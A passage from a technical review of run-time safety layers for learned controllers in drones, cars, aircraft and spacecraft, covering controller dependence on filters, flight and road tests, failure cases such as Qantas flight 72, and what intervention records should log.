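A learned controller can interfere with the safety layer even if it never sends a bad command. If both run on the same processor, a large network can use up the computing time the layer needs. They may also share a power supply, or a sensor that gives both wrong data when it fails. In the flight-test analysis, losing GPS can cause both a loss of separation and a departure from the permitted airspace, the two hazards the layer is meant to prevent.

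Brat and Pai recommend making the monitor as independent as possible of the system it watches. Conditions that cause the main system to fail must not disable the monitor or the backup controller. This can mean separate computers, sensors and power supplies, which add cost and weight.

Brat and Pai also recommend that engineers keep up the normal assurance work on the learned controller. An ASTM International standard supports using safety layers around functions that have not gone through the traditional assurance process, but Brat and Pai disagree, because safety depends on the whole system and a well-made controller is a second line of defence.

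A learned layer can also depend on the controller through its training data. In one version of *FAITH*, the controller did not train on the filtered system. Safety fell slightly, possibly because the controller proposed more unsafe actions, which then filled the filter's training data. Freezing the filter before training the controller removes this influence, and in *FAITH*'s tests it worked about as well as training both together.

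### Training with the layer switched on

Engineers often switch the safety layer on during training to protect the machine, but the controller may then never learn to respect the limits itself. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers to find out how often this happens. They compared guards and filters, each with a stored safe set or a simulated backup path, and trained ten controllers per configuration, each from a different random seed. They tested every controller 100 times with the layer on and 100 times with it off.

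The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. For docking, the layer enforced a speed limit that became stricter near the target. In some configurations, the controller lost reward whenever the layer intervened. The table gives the success rates for a guard with a simulated backup path and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with layer on | Success with layer off |
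|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| docking, 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| docking, 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
| docking, 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| docking, 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a controller trained with a safety layer always risks becoming dependent on it. The random seed partly determines whether dependence develops, and a penalty makes it less likely. Dependence was least likely with guards that use a stored safe set, which intervene at the last moment and so leave the controller more freedom to explore.

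The problem may not show up in success rates. In 2D docking, controllers trained with such a guard and no penalty succeeded in 85% of runs with the guard on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke the limits about 155 times in an average run of 230 steps. Training with a penalty as well reduced this to 1.2 times. Controllers trained with neither a safety layer nor a penalty broke the limits 132 times, so the missing penalty, rather than the guard, was probably the main cause.

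Another configuration recorded the layer's corrections as if they were the controller's own choices. The resulting pendulum controllers lasted the full 200 steps when the layer was on and intervened about 28 times, but lasted 65 steps on average without it.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) found an even larger drop with a barrier-function filter. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random environments. The penalty in their reward grows with both the violation of the barrier condition and the size of the filter's correction.

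| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Controllers trained behind the filter with no penalty did worse, once the filter was removed, than controllers trained without a filter. Yang and colleagues train with both the filter and the penalty so that they can remove the filter afterwards, because a humanoid robot has limited computing power and noisy state estimates. Their robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 0.3 m high without a filter. However, the controller succeeded in 92.7% of simulated runs and failed in about one in 14, so training had made its behavior safer without guaranteeing safety.

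Removing the layer can also reduce performance. The controller in *Learning When to Act* (2026) sets both its input and the wait before its next update. It needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer updates per run with the layer than without it. A reward for stability did not have the same effect, because the controller relied on the layer to make long waits safe.

A controller's dependence on the safety layer may not harm performance if the layer stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with enough training behind a filter, a controller that has no information about the filter can perform as well as one designed with the constraints in mind. Safety constraints during training therefore need not limit how good a controller can become, although researchers have commonly assumed that they do. The result applies to operation with the filter in place,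 so it is compatible with the large drops in performance after the filter is removed.

Changing the safety filter after training may also cause problems. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot controllers to avoid needless interventions, and says it is critical to use the same filter in training and operation. A new filter with a valid safe set would still keep the machine safe, but the controller might trigger it much more often.

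### From the argument to functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. Its standards do not ask for a machine that can never do harm, but for evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Hess and colleagues connect the two by breaking down the rate of severe harm:

rate of severe harm = R_HB × P_E|HB × P_C|E × P_S|C

- R_HB is how often hazardous behaviour occurs.
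- P_E|HB is the probability that it leads to a critical event.
- P_C|E is the probability that nothing can control the critical event.
- P_S|C is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

A safety layer mainly lowers P_C|E. If all the premises hold, the layer can control every critical event and P_C|E is zero.

An invented example shows how much depends on this term. Suppose one in ten hazardous behaviours leads to a critical event, and one in five uncontrolled events causes severe harm.

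| Case | Hazardous behaviour | P_C\|E | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| no layer | once per 100 hours | 50% | once per 10,000 hours |
| layer | once per 100 hours | 0.1% | once per 5 million hours |
| layer, controller depends on it | once per hour | 0.1% | once per 50,000 hours |
| layer, shared sensor causes 5% of critical events | once per 100 hours | 5% | once per 100,000 hours |

Much of the benefit is lost when the controller has come to depend on the layer, even though the layer works as well as before. The last row assumes that the sensor fault always defeats the layer. Such a fault may be very rare in ordinary operation, but P_C|E covers only critical events, some of which the fault causes. Engineers therefore need to know how often the premises fail during critical events, because the failure rate averaged over all operating hours can be far too low.

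Hess and colleagues call a P_C|E of zero an idealisation. It would require accurate measurements and complete knowledge of the possible disturbances, states and inputs. In reality, some disturbances are unknown or change over time, sensors are noisy, and another object can hide an obstacle from view. Engineers often estimate the safe set from noisy data, so its boundary is only probably right.

The proof also applies only within the operating conditions that engineers specified, such as a maximum wind speed. Outside those conditions, the standards that Hess and colleagues review call for a separate fallback that brings the machine to a state of minimal risk.

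Nobody has yet shown how much work a safety layer saves overall. Rowanhill's group needed 51 pieces of evidence, including proofs, simulations and expert reviews, to address just two airworthiness criteria. Hess and colleagues expect layers to reduce testing if one proof can cover a class of similar situations, which is still an open question. They caution that certifying the safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller that the layer supervises.

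## Measured recovery in off-nominal events

A proof applies only when its assumptions hold. Evidence for other situations comes from trials and operation. Most of the tested layers described below are guards, and most override a human pilot or a conventional controller rather than a learned one.

### A drone and an obstacle of unknown size

Berrueta and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that had to fly 12 m to a goal as fast as possible, with an ellipsoidal obstacle in the way. The obstacle extended 0.66 to 0.80 m from its centre, depending on the direction, and no layer was given its exact shape. The group tested each layer in the same 20 trials, which had different starting states, obstacles and gusts of wind. The gusts accelerated the drone by up to 0.12 m/s².

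The main controller followed a fast plan made for a much smaller obstacle, a sphere with a radius of 0.30 m. The recovery mode followed a cautious plan around a sphere of 0.80 m, which was certain to contain the real obstacle. Both were conventional controllers. The group compared three layers:

- A standard barrier-function filter corrected the main controller's input to keep the drone out of the 0.30 m sphere.
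- A backup barrier filter blended the inputs of the main controller and the recovery mode, simulating the recovery mode 6 s ahead.
- A guard let the main controller fly inside a recovery tube around the cautious path, then switched to the recovery mode for the rest of the flight. It switched at a time that it had calculated in advance, or earlier if the drone reached the edge of the tube.

| Layer | Reached the goal | Mean time | Mean path length | Smallest clearance |
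|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard barrier filter | 0 of 20 | – | – | collided |
| backup barrier filter | 20 of 20 | 6.7 s | 13.4 m | 0.227 m |
| guard with a single switch | 20 of 20 | 5.2 s | 12.3 m | 0.146 m |

The drone with the guard arrived first in every trial. In seven trials it reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and the recovery mode kept it inside each time. The proof guarantees safety only for gusts up to a limit, but the drone also stayed in the tube in stronger gusts.

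These results are not a general ranking of the three methods. The standard filter collided because its constraint was wrong. A drone that passes 0.30 m from the centre of this obstacle is at least 0.36 m inside it, so enforcing the constraint perfectly would not have prevented the collision. The other two layers had a recovery plan based on the full 0.80 m. A fair test would have given the standard filter the larger sphere too.

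The backup filter was 1.5 s slower than the guard, probably because it blended the two inputs and took a wider path. A different simulation length or target set might have reduced the difference. Flying the cautious plan from the start would probably have taken about as long as using the guard, since the tube kept the guarded drone within 8 cm of the position that plan prescribed for each moment, even before the switch.

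Even after twenty successes, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence), assuming the trials are a random sample of such flights. The comparison includes no flights without a layer, so nobody can calculate from it how much clearance each layer added.

An 8 cm tube gives the main controller little freedom, so Berrueta and colleagues also tried to enlarge tubes. Their program repeatedly bends and inflates a tube, accepting each new shape only after checking its whole boundary. They tested it on a system with two state variables for which they knew the largest safe set exactly. After eight accepted changes, the tube had more than twice its original area and covered 83% of the largest safe set. Most of the gain came from choosing a better starting ellipse, as the final tube was only 4.7% larger than the best tube without further bending.

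### A racing car in the rain

The group also tested their guard on a full-size autonomous racing car, which drove for 30 minutes in the rain at up to 20 m/s at Putnam Park Road Course in the United States. The main controller followed an aggressive line that relied on more grip than the wet track provided, while the recovery mode followed a more conservative one. Both used planners that predicted the car's path 5 s ahead and updated it about ten times a second.

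The guard watched two numbers: the sideways distance e from the conservative line, in metres, and the rate ė at which this distance changed, in metres per second. It combined them into an energy

V = ½(0.5e² + 1.5ė²)

and the tube contained all states with V ≤ 0.5. The car could be up to 1.41 m from the line if it was not drifting, or drift at up to 0.82 m/s if it was exactly on the line.

The handover between the two controllers took about half a second, so the guard had to estimate how V would change during that time. It calculated

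G = 1.5ė × (sideways acceleration under the recovery mode − sideways acceleration under the main controller)

A negative G means the recovery mode would reduce V faster than the main controller. To first order, running the recovery mode for half a second changes V by 0.5G compared with staying on the main controller. The guard therefore looked for the first moment when V was predicted to exceed 0.5 − 0.5G.

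For example, suppose the car is predicted to be 0.8 m from the line and drifting outward at 0.4 m/s. Then V = 0.28. If the recovery mode would accelerate the car inward by 0.5 m/s² more than the main controller, G = −0.3 and the threshold rises to 0.65. A threshold above 0.5 could let the main controller keep running after the car had left the tube. The guard therefore also found the first predicted exit from the tube and always chose a switching time before both moments.

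It searched the remaining time for a point when waiting longer would no longer improve the switch. Its cost function included the energy, the effect of the handover and the abruptness of the change in inputs. It ignored a predicted violation unless several planner updates in a row placed the violation at about the same point on the track, so a single bad prediction could not cause a switch.

The guard switched eight times during the run, and the car recovered each time. In one corner, the prediction crossed the threshold 1.68 s ahead. The guard scheduled the switch for 0.75 s ahead, leaving 0.93 s in reserve. The error peaked at less than 0.5 m and its rate at less than 0.5 m/s. Even if both peaks had occurred together, V would have reached at most half its limit.

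Berrueta and colleagues report the sum of the two errors for all eight recoveries, adding the value in metres to the value in metres per second.

| | Just before the switch | After recovery |
|---|---|---|
| range over eight recoveries | 0.25–0.80 | below 0.09 |
| median | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Every starting state was inside the tube, because even a sum of 0.80 made up entirely of drift would give V = 0.48. The car therefore recovered most of its margin within the tube. The test does not cover late interventions, where the car is already outside the tube at the switch.

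This is stronger evidence than the drone simulation because the tyres, the rain and the delays were real. But after only eight successes, the failure rate could still be as high as 31%, with 95% confidence. The main controller was a conventional planner, and a learned controller might leave the line more suddenly. The guard also needed a prediction of the main controller's actions, and many neural networks do not provide one.

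*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tests a Simplex guard that also limits sideways deviation from a path. Engineers identify the properties of each candidate controller beforehand. During operation, the guard uses these properties and the current conditions to work out the states from which a controller can bring the machine back. In three runs, the deviation stayed below the 1.0 m limit. The guard intervened three times in total, for at most 1.05 s.

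The extra calculation took 0.028 ms on average, under 0.1% of the 50 ms control period. The slowest took 4.13 ms, almost 150 times as long but still well within the period. Engineers have to plan for the worst case, and according to the paper, the difference needs further investigation.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Auto GCAS is the F-16 ground-collision system mentioned in the first section. Kerianne Hobbs of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) classes it as switching-based run time assurance, so it belongs with the guards. It acts as a safety layer for a human pilot rather than a learned controller.

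AFRL says the system gets the aircraft's position from GPS and compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map. It starts the recovery only at the last instant. According to Defence Blog, the pilot does not have to act but can override the system.

The system is designed to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. AFRL calls these the most common cause of lost aircraft and deaths in fighter aviation. They can happen when a pilot faints under high acceleration, becomes disoriented, fixates on a target or has too much to do. The aircraft still responds normally in these cases, so the assumptions behind the recovery manoeuvre usually hold. These cases don't test how the system performs with weak actuators or a false GPS position.

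Hobbs and colleagues describe the May 2016 recovery of an aircraft whose student pilot had lost consciousness. The aircraft was turning at more than 400 knots over Arizona when it began to dive.

| Altitude | What happened |
|---|---|
| over 17,000 ft | the aircraft began to descend |
| 12,500 ft | the instructor, watching from another aircraft, told the student to recover |
| 11,000 ft | the instructor repeated the call, and the cockpit had just warned "altitude, altitude" |
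| 9,000 ft | the instructor called a third time, and Auto GCAS took over |
| about 8,000 ft | the cockpit warning changed to "pull up" |

The aircraft had fallen from over 17,000 to under 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds, an average of more than 900 ft per second. At that rate, it would have fallen the remaining height of less than 3,000 ft in at most 3.3 s. The first cockpit warning came about two seconds before the takeover, so a warning alone would have helped only a conscious pilot with very fast reactions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates what appears to be the same recovery to 5 May and reports that the pilot, from an allied country, later met members of the team that had tested the system.

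On 14 May 2020, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced that Auto GCAS had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s. Defence Blog reported that more than 600 US Air Force F-16s had the system. The number of saves has probably risen since, because the system is still in service and has spread to more aircraft. AFRL dates its introduction on the F-35 to 2019. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that engineers are still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin installing it on two more aircraft types.

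Counting an event as a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. This is easy when the pilot is unconscious and harder when a disoriented pilot might have noticed the danger a second later. A count of saves also omits crashes that the system failed to prevent and nuisance activations, in which it takes over although the pilot would have recovered in time. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so frequent nuisance activations could disrupt their missions and make them want to switch the system off.

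Acting at the last instant keeps nuisance activations rare, but it leaves little margin. In the 2016 dive, starting the recovery one second earlier would have saved roughly 900 ft of altitude. But that earlier trigger would also have interrupted any pilot who planned to pull up within that second. A measure of the system's performance therefore needs to count unnecessary takeovers as well as saves.

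### Flight tests with an AI-enabled pilot

The company Shield AI is developing a similar guard for Hivemind, its AI-enabled software for flying aircraft. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes three flight tests from 2025.

In June, a Cessna 170 carrying the ground-collision monitor flew towards simulated terrain, and the monitor issued "pull up" alerts. This tested danger detection but not automatic takeover.

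In August, the company put Hivemind in the loop for the first time, on a small remote-controlled aircraft. Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain, and the guard intervened to prevent the virtual collision. Of the three tests, this one comes closest to a safety layer over a learned pilot, but Logan does not say how much of Hivemind is learned, how often the team repeated the test or how much clearance remained. The test shows that the guard can override the software in flight, but not how much margin it restores.

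In November, the team added a monitor that keeps the aircraft away from other traffic, whose positions it receives by radio. They flew a Bearhawk 5 through four kinds of encounter: overtaking, head-on, crossing at a shallow angle and climbing into another aircraft's path. They also tested the two monitors together, with traffic on the right and terrain in the way. The aircraft avoided both by turning left and climbing.

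The combined test checks whether the guard can satisfy both constraints at once. Here it could, because the aircraft could escape to the left. A harder case would put traffic on both sides and above, so the guard would have to act before the aircraft entered the gap. Shield AI's next planned system is meant to handle aircraft that the sensors detect late or that manoeuvre unexpectedly.

### Letting a controller find the fault

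A guard can also intervene too early. Suppose a fault reverses an actuator, so that a command to turn a spacecraft left turns it right. An adaptive controller can detect this only by issuing a command and observing the wrong response, so the pointing error grows for a short time. A guard that treats any growing error as a failure will take over while the controller is learning how to recover.

For example, a spacecraft is pointing 1° away from its target. The controller commands an angular acceleration of 0.1°/s² towards the target, but a fault reverses it.

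| Time | Pointing error | Rate of change | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.0° | 0°/s | commands the wrong direction without knowing it |
| 2 s | 1.2° | 0.2°/s | identifies the fault and reverses its command |
| 4 s | 1.4° | 0°/s | begins to reduce the error |
| 8 s | 0.6° | −0.4°/s | starts to slow down before the target |

A guard set to take over at 1.3° does so after about 2.6 s, when the learned controller has already identified the fault and is slowing the spacecraft. If the guard is latched, the learned controller never regains control. The backup controller may also be worse than the learned one, because a backup that assumes healthy actuators will turn the spacecraft the wrong way.

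Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, studies recovery from actuator faults in a detailed spacecraft simulation. The learned controller uses rapid motor adaptation, which infers hidden actuator faults from the spacecraft's motion. It recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator and 94.4% of those that changed its strength, as long as the faults were within the range used in training. Neither a conventional controller that did not account for faults nor a network trained from scratch without the adaptation method recovered from any. The best classical adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the changes in strength.

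The learned controller recovered in only 57–67% of cases outside the training range, even after retraining. Training it on four times as much data from within that range made recovery worse. Widening the range of faults in training mattered more than adding examples of familiar ones.

A guard with nine rules about permitted behaviour supervises the controller. A model checker, a program that searches all possible behaviours of a model for violations, proved that the guard's predictor is sound, but Shojaei found that a latching guard could still suppress a controller that was able to recover. The proposed remedy sets a deadline for the controller and accounts for whether it is still adapting. With this change, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the guard still caught cases where the controller did not recover.

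Shojaei sets the deadline by split conformal prediction. In general, this method works as follows:

1. Run the controller on n faults that played no part in its training, and record how long each recovery takes.
2. Sort the times from shortest to longest.
3. Choose a permitted error rate α and take the time in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the deadline.

With 99 trial faults and α = 5%, the deadline is the 95th shortest recovery time. If a new fault comes from the same distribution as the trial faults, the controller has at least a 95% chance of recovering by the deadline. If it has not recovered by then, the guard takes over, because the controller is either unusually slow or unable to recover.

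If only 94% of trial runs recover at all, no finite recovery deadline can cover 95% of them. Engineers then have to accept a lower percentage or calculate the deadline from the successful runs alone, in which case the 95% applies only to faults from which the controller can recover.

The deadline also limits only time, while safety depends on the state, so a spacecraft can break a hard limit before the deadline, for example by pointing a delicate instrument at the Sun. Engineers still need a safe set and a backup controller that works under the fault. The deadline is useful only if it expires before the backup controller must act. For a spacecraft far from any limit, the deadline may allow many seconds of poor pointing, but for the vehicle from the earlier sections, coasting at 6 m/s with 8 m to the obstacle, it can allow only 0.73 s.

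### Crossing back is not the same as recovering

A system that re-enters its safe set may leave it again. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) demonstrates this in a comparison of three controllers based on a barrier function h. The system starts outside the safe set, at h = −1.35, and some parameters in its equations of motion are unknown. One controller is given their true values, a naive controller makes no allowance for model error, and an adaptive controller learns from the motion and keeps a margin for the remaining error.

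| Controller | First reaches h = 0 | h after 5 s | Stays in the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows the true values | 0.636 s | 1.20 | yes |
| naive, no margin | 0.707 s | −5.32 | no |
| adaptive, with margin | 0.528 s | 1.18 | yes |

The naive controller appears to have recovered after 0.707 s, but at 5 s the system is farther outside, by the same measure, than it was at the start. A test that recorded only the first return would count all three runs as successes. Recovery time is therefore meaningful only if the margin then stays at the required level.

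The adaptive controller returns even faster than the controller that knows the true values, probably because its margin makes it apply more input than necessary. The theory guarantees that both return within 2.324 s. That is the better figure for planning, because a different starting point or different unknown values could make recovery slower than it was here.

### Qantas flight 72: a protection that caused harm

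On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising from Singapore to Perth when its flight control computers, which did not use a learned controller, suddenly pitched the nose down. They did so again less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, many because they hit the cabin ceiling. The crew diverted to an airfield in Western Australia and landed safely.

The A330 has flight-envelope protection, which can override the pilots' commands to keep the aircraft within safe limits. It is a conventional, deterministic system that does a similar job to the three layers, though it is not strictly one of them. One of its functions lowers the nose if the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes large enough to risk a stall.

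Three redundant units supplied this angle, and the computers compared their readings, but one unit had begun to send brief false values. Australian investigators found a flaw in how the computers handled these values. When a reading jumped, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 s and then accepted the current one. If a second false value was present at the end of the 1.2 s, the computers treated it as real.

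The aircraft was not close to a stall, so there was no lost margin to restore. The protection responded correctly to a false indication of a dangerous angle of attack, and its response caused the injuries. Engineers who test a safety layer therefore need to simulate false alarms during normal operation as well as real emergencies. They also need to count the effects of the intervention, such as the force on passengers, as hazards.

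All three layers can intervene wrongly. A guard can hand over control unnecessarily, a barrier-function filter can apply a large correction, and a governor can move the target to the wrong place. Bencatel and colleagues ran a related test of governors in rollover simulations, where large errors in the measured roll angle could make one version of the governor fail almost completely.

Waiting for a second reading before acting would prevent some false alarms, but it would also delay recovery when the alarm is real. The safe set has to allow for this delay, just as it does for slow brakes.

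## What an intervention record should contain

An intervention record should store enough data for engineers to determine afterwards what the safety layer did, why, and whether it was right. Because the layers are deterministic, a complete record lets someone else repeat the layer's calculation and get the same result.

### Two kinds of traceability

Engineers use the word "traceability" in two senses. In software development, it means following a safety requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirement. Brat and Pai recommend doing both for monitors, so that engineers can confirm that the code implements its requirements and nothing else. In an investigation, traceability means following an event back to its cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls a similar property "auditability", which requires that authorised people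 be able to reconstruct and verify an automated agent's decisions during operation and afterwards.

An intervention record should name the requirement behind the active constraint, which is the constraint that made the layer change the signal. If the layer brakes the vehicle, an investigator can then trace the braking to the constraint, the requirement and the hazard analysis that produced the requirement. Without this information, a log might show the braking but not which of several rules caused it. A development trace can't fill that gap, because it shows which code stops the vehicle from touching an obstacle but not whether that code braked the vehicle on a particular day.

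In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues show how to carry a requirement's ID into the code. Their example is an air-taxi monitor that checks the positions other aircraft broadcast by radio. Engineers give each requirement a unique ID and repeat it beside the matching part of a formal specification. A compiler then copies the ID into the source code it generates.

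The specification is written in RTLola, a language for runtime monitors. Input streams carry incoming data, output streams calculate new values from it, and triggers issue a message when a condition becomes true. One requirement is that the system validate the broadcast positions every 10 s. The specification counts the validations in the last 10 s, and a trigger issues a warning if there are none. Before generating code, the RTLola tools check that no stream depends on its own current value and calculate how much memory each stream needs.

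A monitor for the vehicle in the earlier sections could take the proposed and issued braking as input streams and trigger when their difference exceeds a threshold. If the trigger's message includes the requirement's ID, the ID reaches the log automatically.

An ID shows where a piece of code came from, but the code can still be wrong. Another requirement in the same example limits the error in an aircraft's bearing. In the printed specification, the stream for this requirement is true when the error is above the limit, but the trigger fires when the stream is false. This is probably a slip in an illustration, but such a monitor would warn about good data and not about bad data, even though every ID is correct.

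### Fields common to all three layers

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on the flight recorder. It would store sensor inputs, actuator outputs, internal status and high-level decisions. The record for a safety layer needs to be more specific, because the actuator output alone does not show whether the layer changed the controller's command.

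| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| record number and synchronised time | puts events in order and reveals missing records |
| state estimate and its uncertainty | the layer bases its decision on them |
| age and validity of each sensor reading | reveals decisions based on old or faulty data |
| proposed and issued signal | the difference between them is the intervention |
| active constraint and its requirement | links the event to the safety argument |
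| margin before and after | shows how close the machine came to a limit and whether it recovered |
| computation status and time | distinguishes a lack of safe inputs from a failure to find one |
| versions of the model, safe set, parameters, layer software and learned controller | allows engineers to repeat the calculation with the right files |

An intervention record should account for differences between clocks, because each device usually has its own. At 6 m/s, a 50 ms difference corresponds to 0.3 m of travel. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a clock that never runs backwards and a record of each device's offset and drift. They also link each event to the events that caused it, because the order in which messages arrive does not prove which device acted first. With these links, an investigator can distinguish between a bad proposal,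 a proposal that the safety layer blocked, and a device that failed to carry out its command.

A safety filter needs fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out. The record should therefore show when each distance was measured. If a reading of 8 m is half a second old and the vehicle has since moved 3 m closer, the actual distance is 5 m.

The proposed signal should be the learned controller's original output, before any other software limits it. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) shows that limiting this output before it reaches the filter can change how the filter divides its correction among several actuators.

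They also give three useful values for the computation status. Their procedure can verify that the issued input satisfies the constraints, verify that no permitted input does, or leave the question unresolved because of rounding errors. Ordinary solvers may not make this distinction. In their tests, one general-purpose solver failed on 7 of 1,920 problems that had a solution. All seven were close to the actuators' limits, where an investigator would most want to know whether a safe input existed. If the solver fails, the record should also name the fallback that took over.

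Versions matter because engineers may update a controller many times. Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, list drift between controller versions among the risks of control systems that rely on cloud services. Even one wrong parameter can greatly change a reconstruction. In the braking example, the barrier-function filter with γ = 2 brakes at less than 0.1 m/s² when it first acts. With γ = 1, it would brake at about 2.5 m/s² in the same state. A version name is not enough if someone can edit the file without renaming it, so engineers can also store a hash, a short digest that changes whenever the file does.

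### Fields for each layer

| Layer | Additional fields |
|---|---|
| command governor | requested, previous and issued targets; κ; the limit that determined κ |
| barrier-function filter | h; α; the rate of change of h under the proposed input; the slack and multiplier of each constraint |
| invariant-set guard | the test that failed; the backup controller used; minimum hold (dwell time); times of takeover and hand-back; release condition |

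For a governor, κ alone is ambiguous. A κ of 0.5 could mean that the issued target is 4 m short of the request or 4 mm short, so the record needs both the requested and issued targets. A κ of 0 can mean either that the last target was safe but any step towards the request was not, or that no target was safe and the governor kept the last one as a fallback. The computation status distinguishes these cases.

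For a filter, a constraint's multiplier measures how strongly that constraint pushed the input away from the proposal, and is zero if the constraint had no effect. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) gives a formula for the issued input that handles any number of constraints and depends on which are active. If the record doesn't show which constraints were active, an investigator has to infer the constraint. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026) does this for one robot observing another, using the state, the proposed input and the issued input, but the answer is unique only under certain conditions. For example, if the vehicle also had to obey a speed limit, braking at 2 m/s² could come from either the speed limit or the original constraint.

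Multipliers can be ambiguous when two constraints require exactly the same braking, because a solver may attribute the correction to either one. The slack, the amount by which an input satisfies or misses each constraint, shows that both were active. The filter in *ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) returns a value for each barrier function along with the safe action and a diagnostic flag, so the logger doesn't need to recalculate the barrier values.

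A guard's record should continue while the backup controller is active and include the inputs the learned controller proposes during that time. In the earlier example of a spacecraft with a reversed actuator, these inputs would show that the learned controller had already identified the fault when the guard took over.

### A sample record

In the braking example from Hess and colleagues, the vehicle starts 8 m from the obstacle and coasts at 6 m/s. Suppose the barrier-function filter runs 100 times a second. At 0.23 s, h is 3.02 m and the filter passes the proposal on. It first intervenes at 0.24 s. In the record below, the requirement ID, sensor status, computing time and versions are invented. The other values follow from the example.

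| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| record number, time | 25, 0.240 s |
| distance to obstacle, speed | 6.56 m, 6.00 m/s |
| sensor status | valid, 1 ms old |
| proposed acceleration | 0 m/s² |
| issued acceleration | −0.067 m/s² |
| requirement | SR-1: do not touch the obstacle |
| active constraint | ḣ ≥ −2h, with h = distance − v²/10 |
| h | 2.96 m |
| lowest permitted ḣ | −5.92 m/s |
| ḣ under the proposed input | −6.00 m/s |
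| multiplier | 0.056 |
| time until full braking is necessary | 0.49 s |
| computation | verified feasible, 0.02 ms |
| versions | model 3, barrier 2, parameters 7, layer 4, controller 12 |
| h at the next check | 2.90 m |

A reader can check the filter's decision from these numbers. Coasting misses the condition by 0.08 m/s. At this speed, each 1 m/s² of braking raises ḣ by v/5 = 1.2 m/s, so the filter needs 0.08/1.2 = 0.067 m/s² of braking. The multiplier gives the same result, since 0.056 × 1.2 = 0.067.

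The correction is mild and early, at just over 1% of full braking and almost half a second before an ideal guard would have to act. To find out from the record why the learned controller proposed coasting, engineers would also need the controller's version, its own inputs and any internal memory.

The value in the last row becomes available 10 ms after the decision. The logger can write it as a second record that refers to the first. This is better than editing the first record, because a log that permits edits is harder to protect against tampering.

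The record gives the margin in metres and in seconds, so people who don't know how the designers chose the barrier function h can still use it.

### Deciding what counts as an intervention

Rounding alone can make the issued signal differ from the proposed one, so the simplest rule, counting every difference, can record rounding errors as interventions. In tests by Autenrieb and colleagues, calculated inputs missed the barrier condition by up to about 6 × 10⁻¹², a physically meaningless amount. A sensible threshold for counting an intervention is above rounding errors and the actuator's resolution but below any correction that affects the machine.

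The choice of threshold changes the result even in the braking example. With a threshold of 0.1 m/s², the sample record no longer counts, and the intervention begins at 0.25 s. With 0.5 m/s², it begins at 0.29 s. The logger should therefore store both signals whatever the threshold, so that others can apply a different one.

When a layer changes several inputs, engineers need one number for the whole correction. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) weights the correction to each input as the filter's own objective does, which lets engineers combine, for example, a steering angle with a braking force.

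Engineers should fix the threshold for counting a correction as an intervention before a trial, or they could later choose one that hides frequent small corrections. To prove that nobody changed it, they can use the method of Ma and colleagues, whose software writes the criteria for a training run to a file beforehand and stores the file's hash.

One danger can also produce many interventions. The chattering guard described earlier, on a vehicle with unexpectedly strong brakes, switches roughly 90 times a second. A stop from 6 m/s takes 1.2 s, so the log would contain about 110 interventions for one obstacle. Engineers can group them into an episode, for example by joining interventions less than 0.5 s apart. For each episode, they would keep:

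- the start and end times
- the number of switches
- the largest and total corrections
- the lowest margin

The number of switches shows whether the guard chattered.

A flight simulation by Autenrieb and colleagues shows how much grouping samples into episodes can change the count of interventions. Their filter kept an aircraft's angle of attack below a limit and changed the command in 1,088 of 2,200 samples (49%), at 100 samples a second. The requested angle exceeded the limit only once, for 11 s (1,100 samples), so these changes probably made up only one or a few episodes.

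Grouping can also hide information. If a second obstacle appears 0.4 s after the first, the rule above merges two separate dangers into one episode. Starting a new episode whenever the active constraint or the obstacle changes avoids this.

### Data from before, after and between interventions

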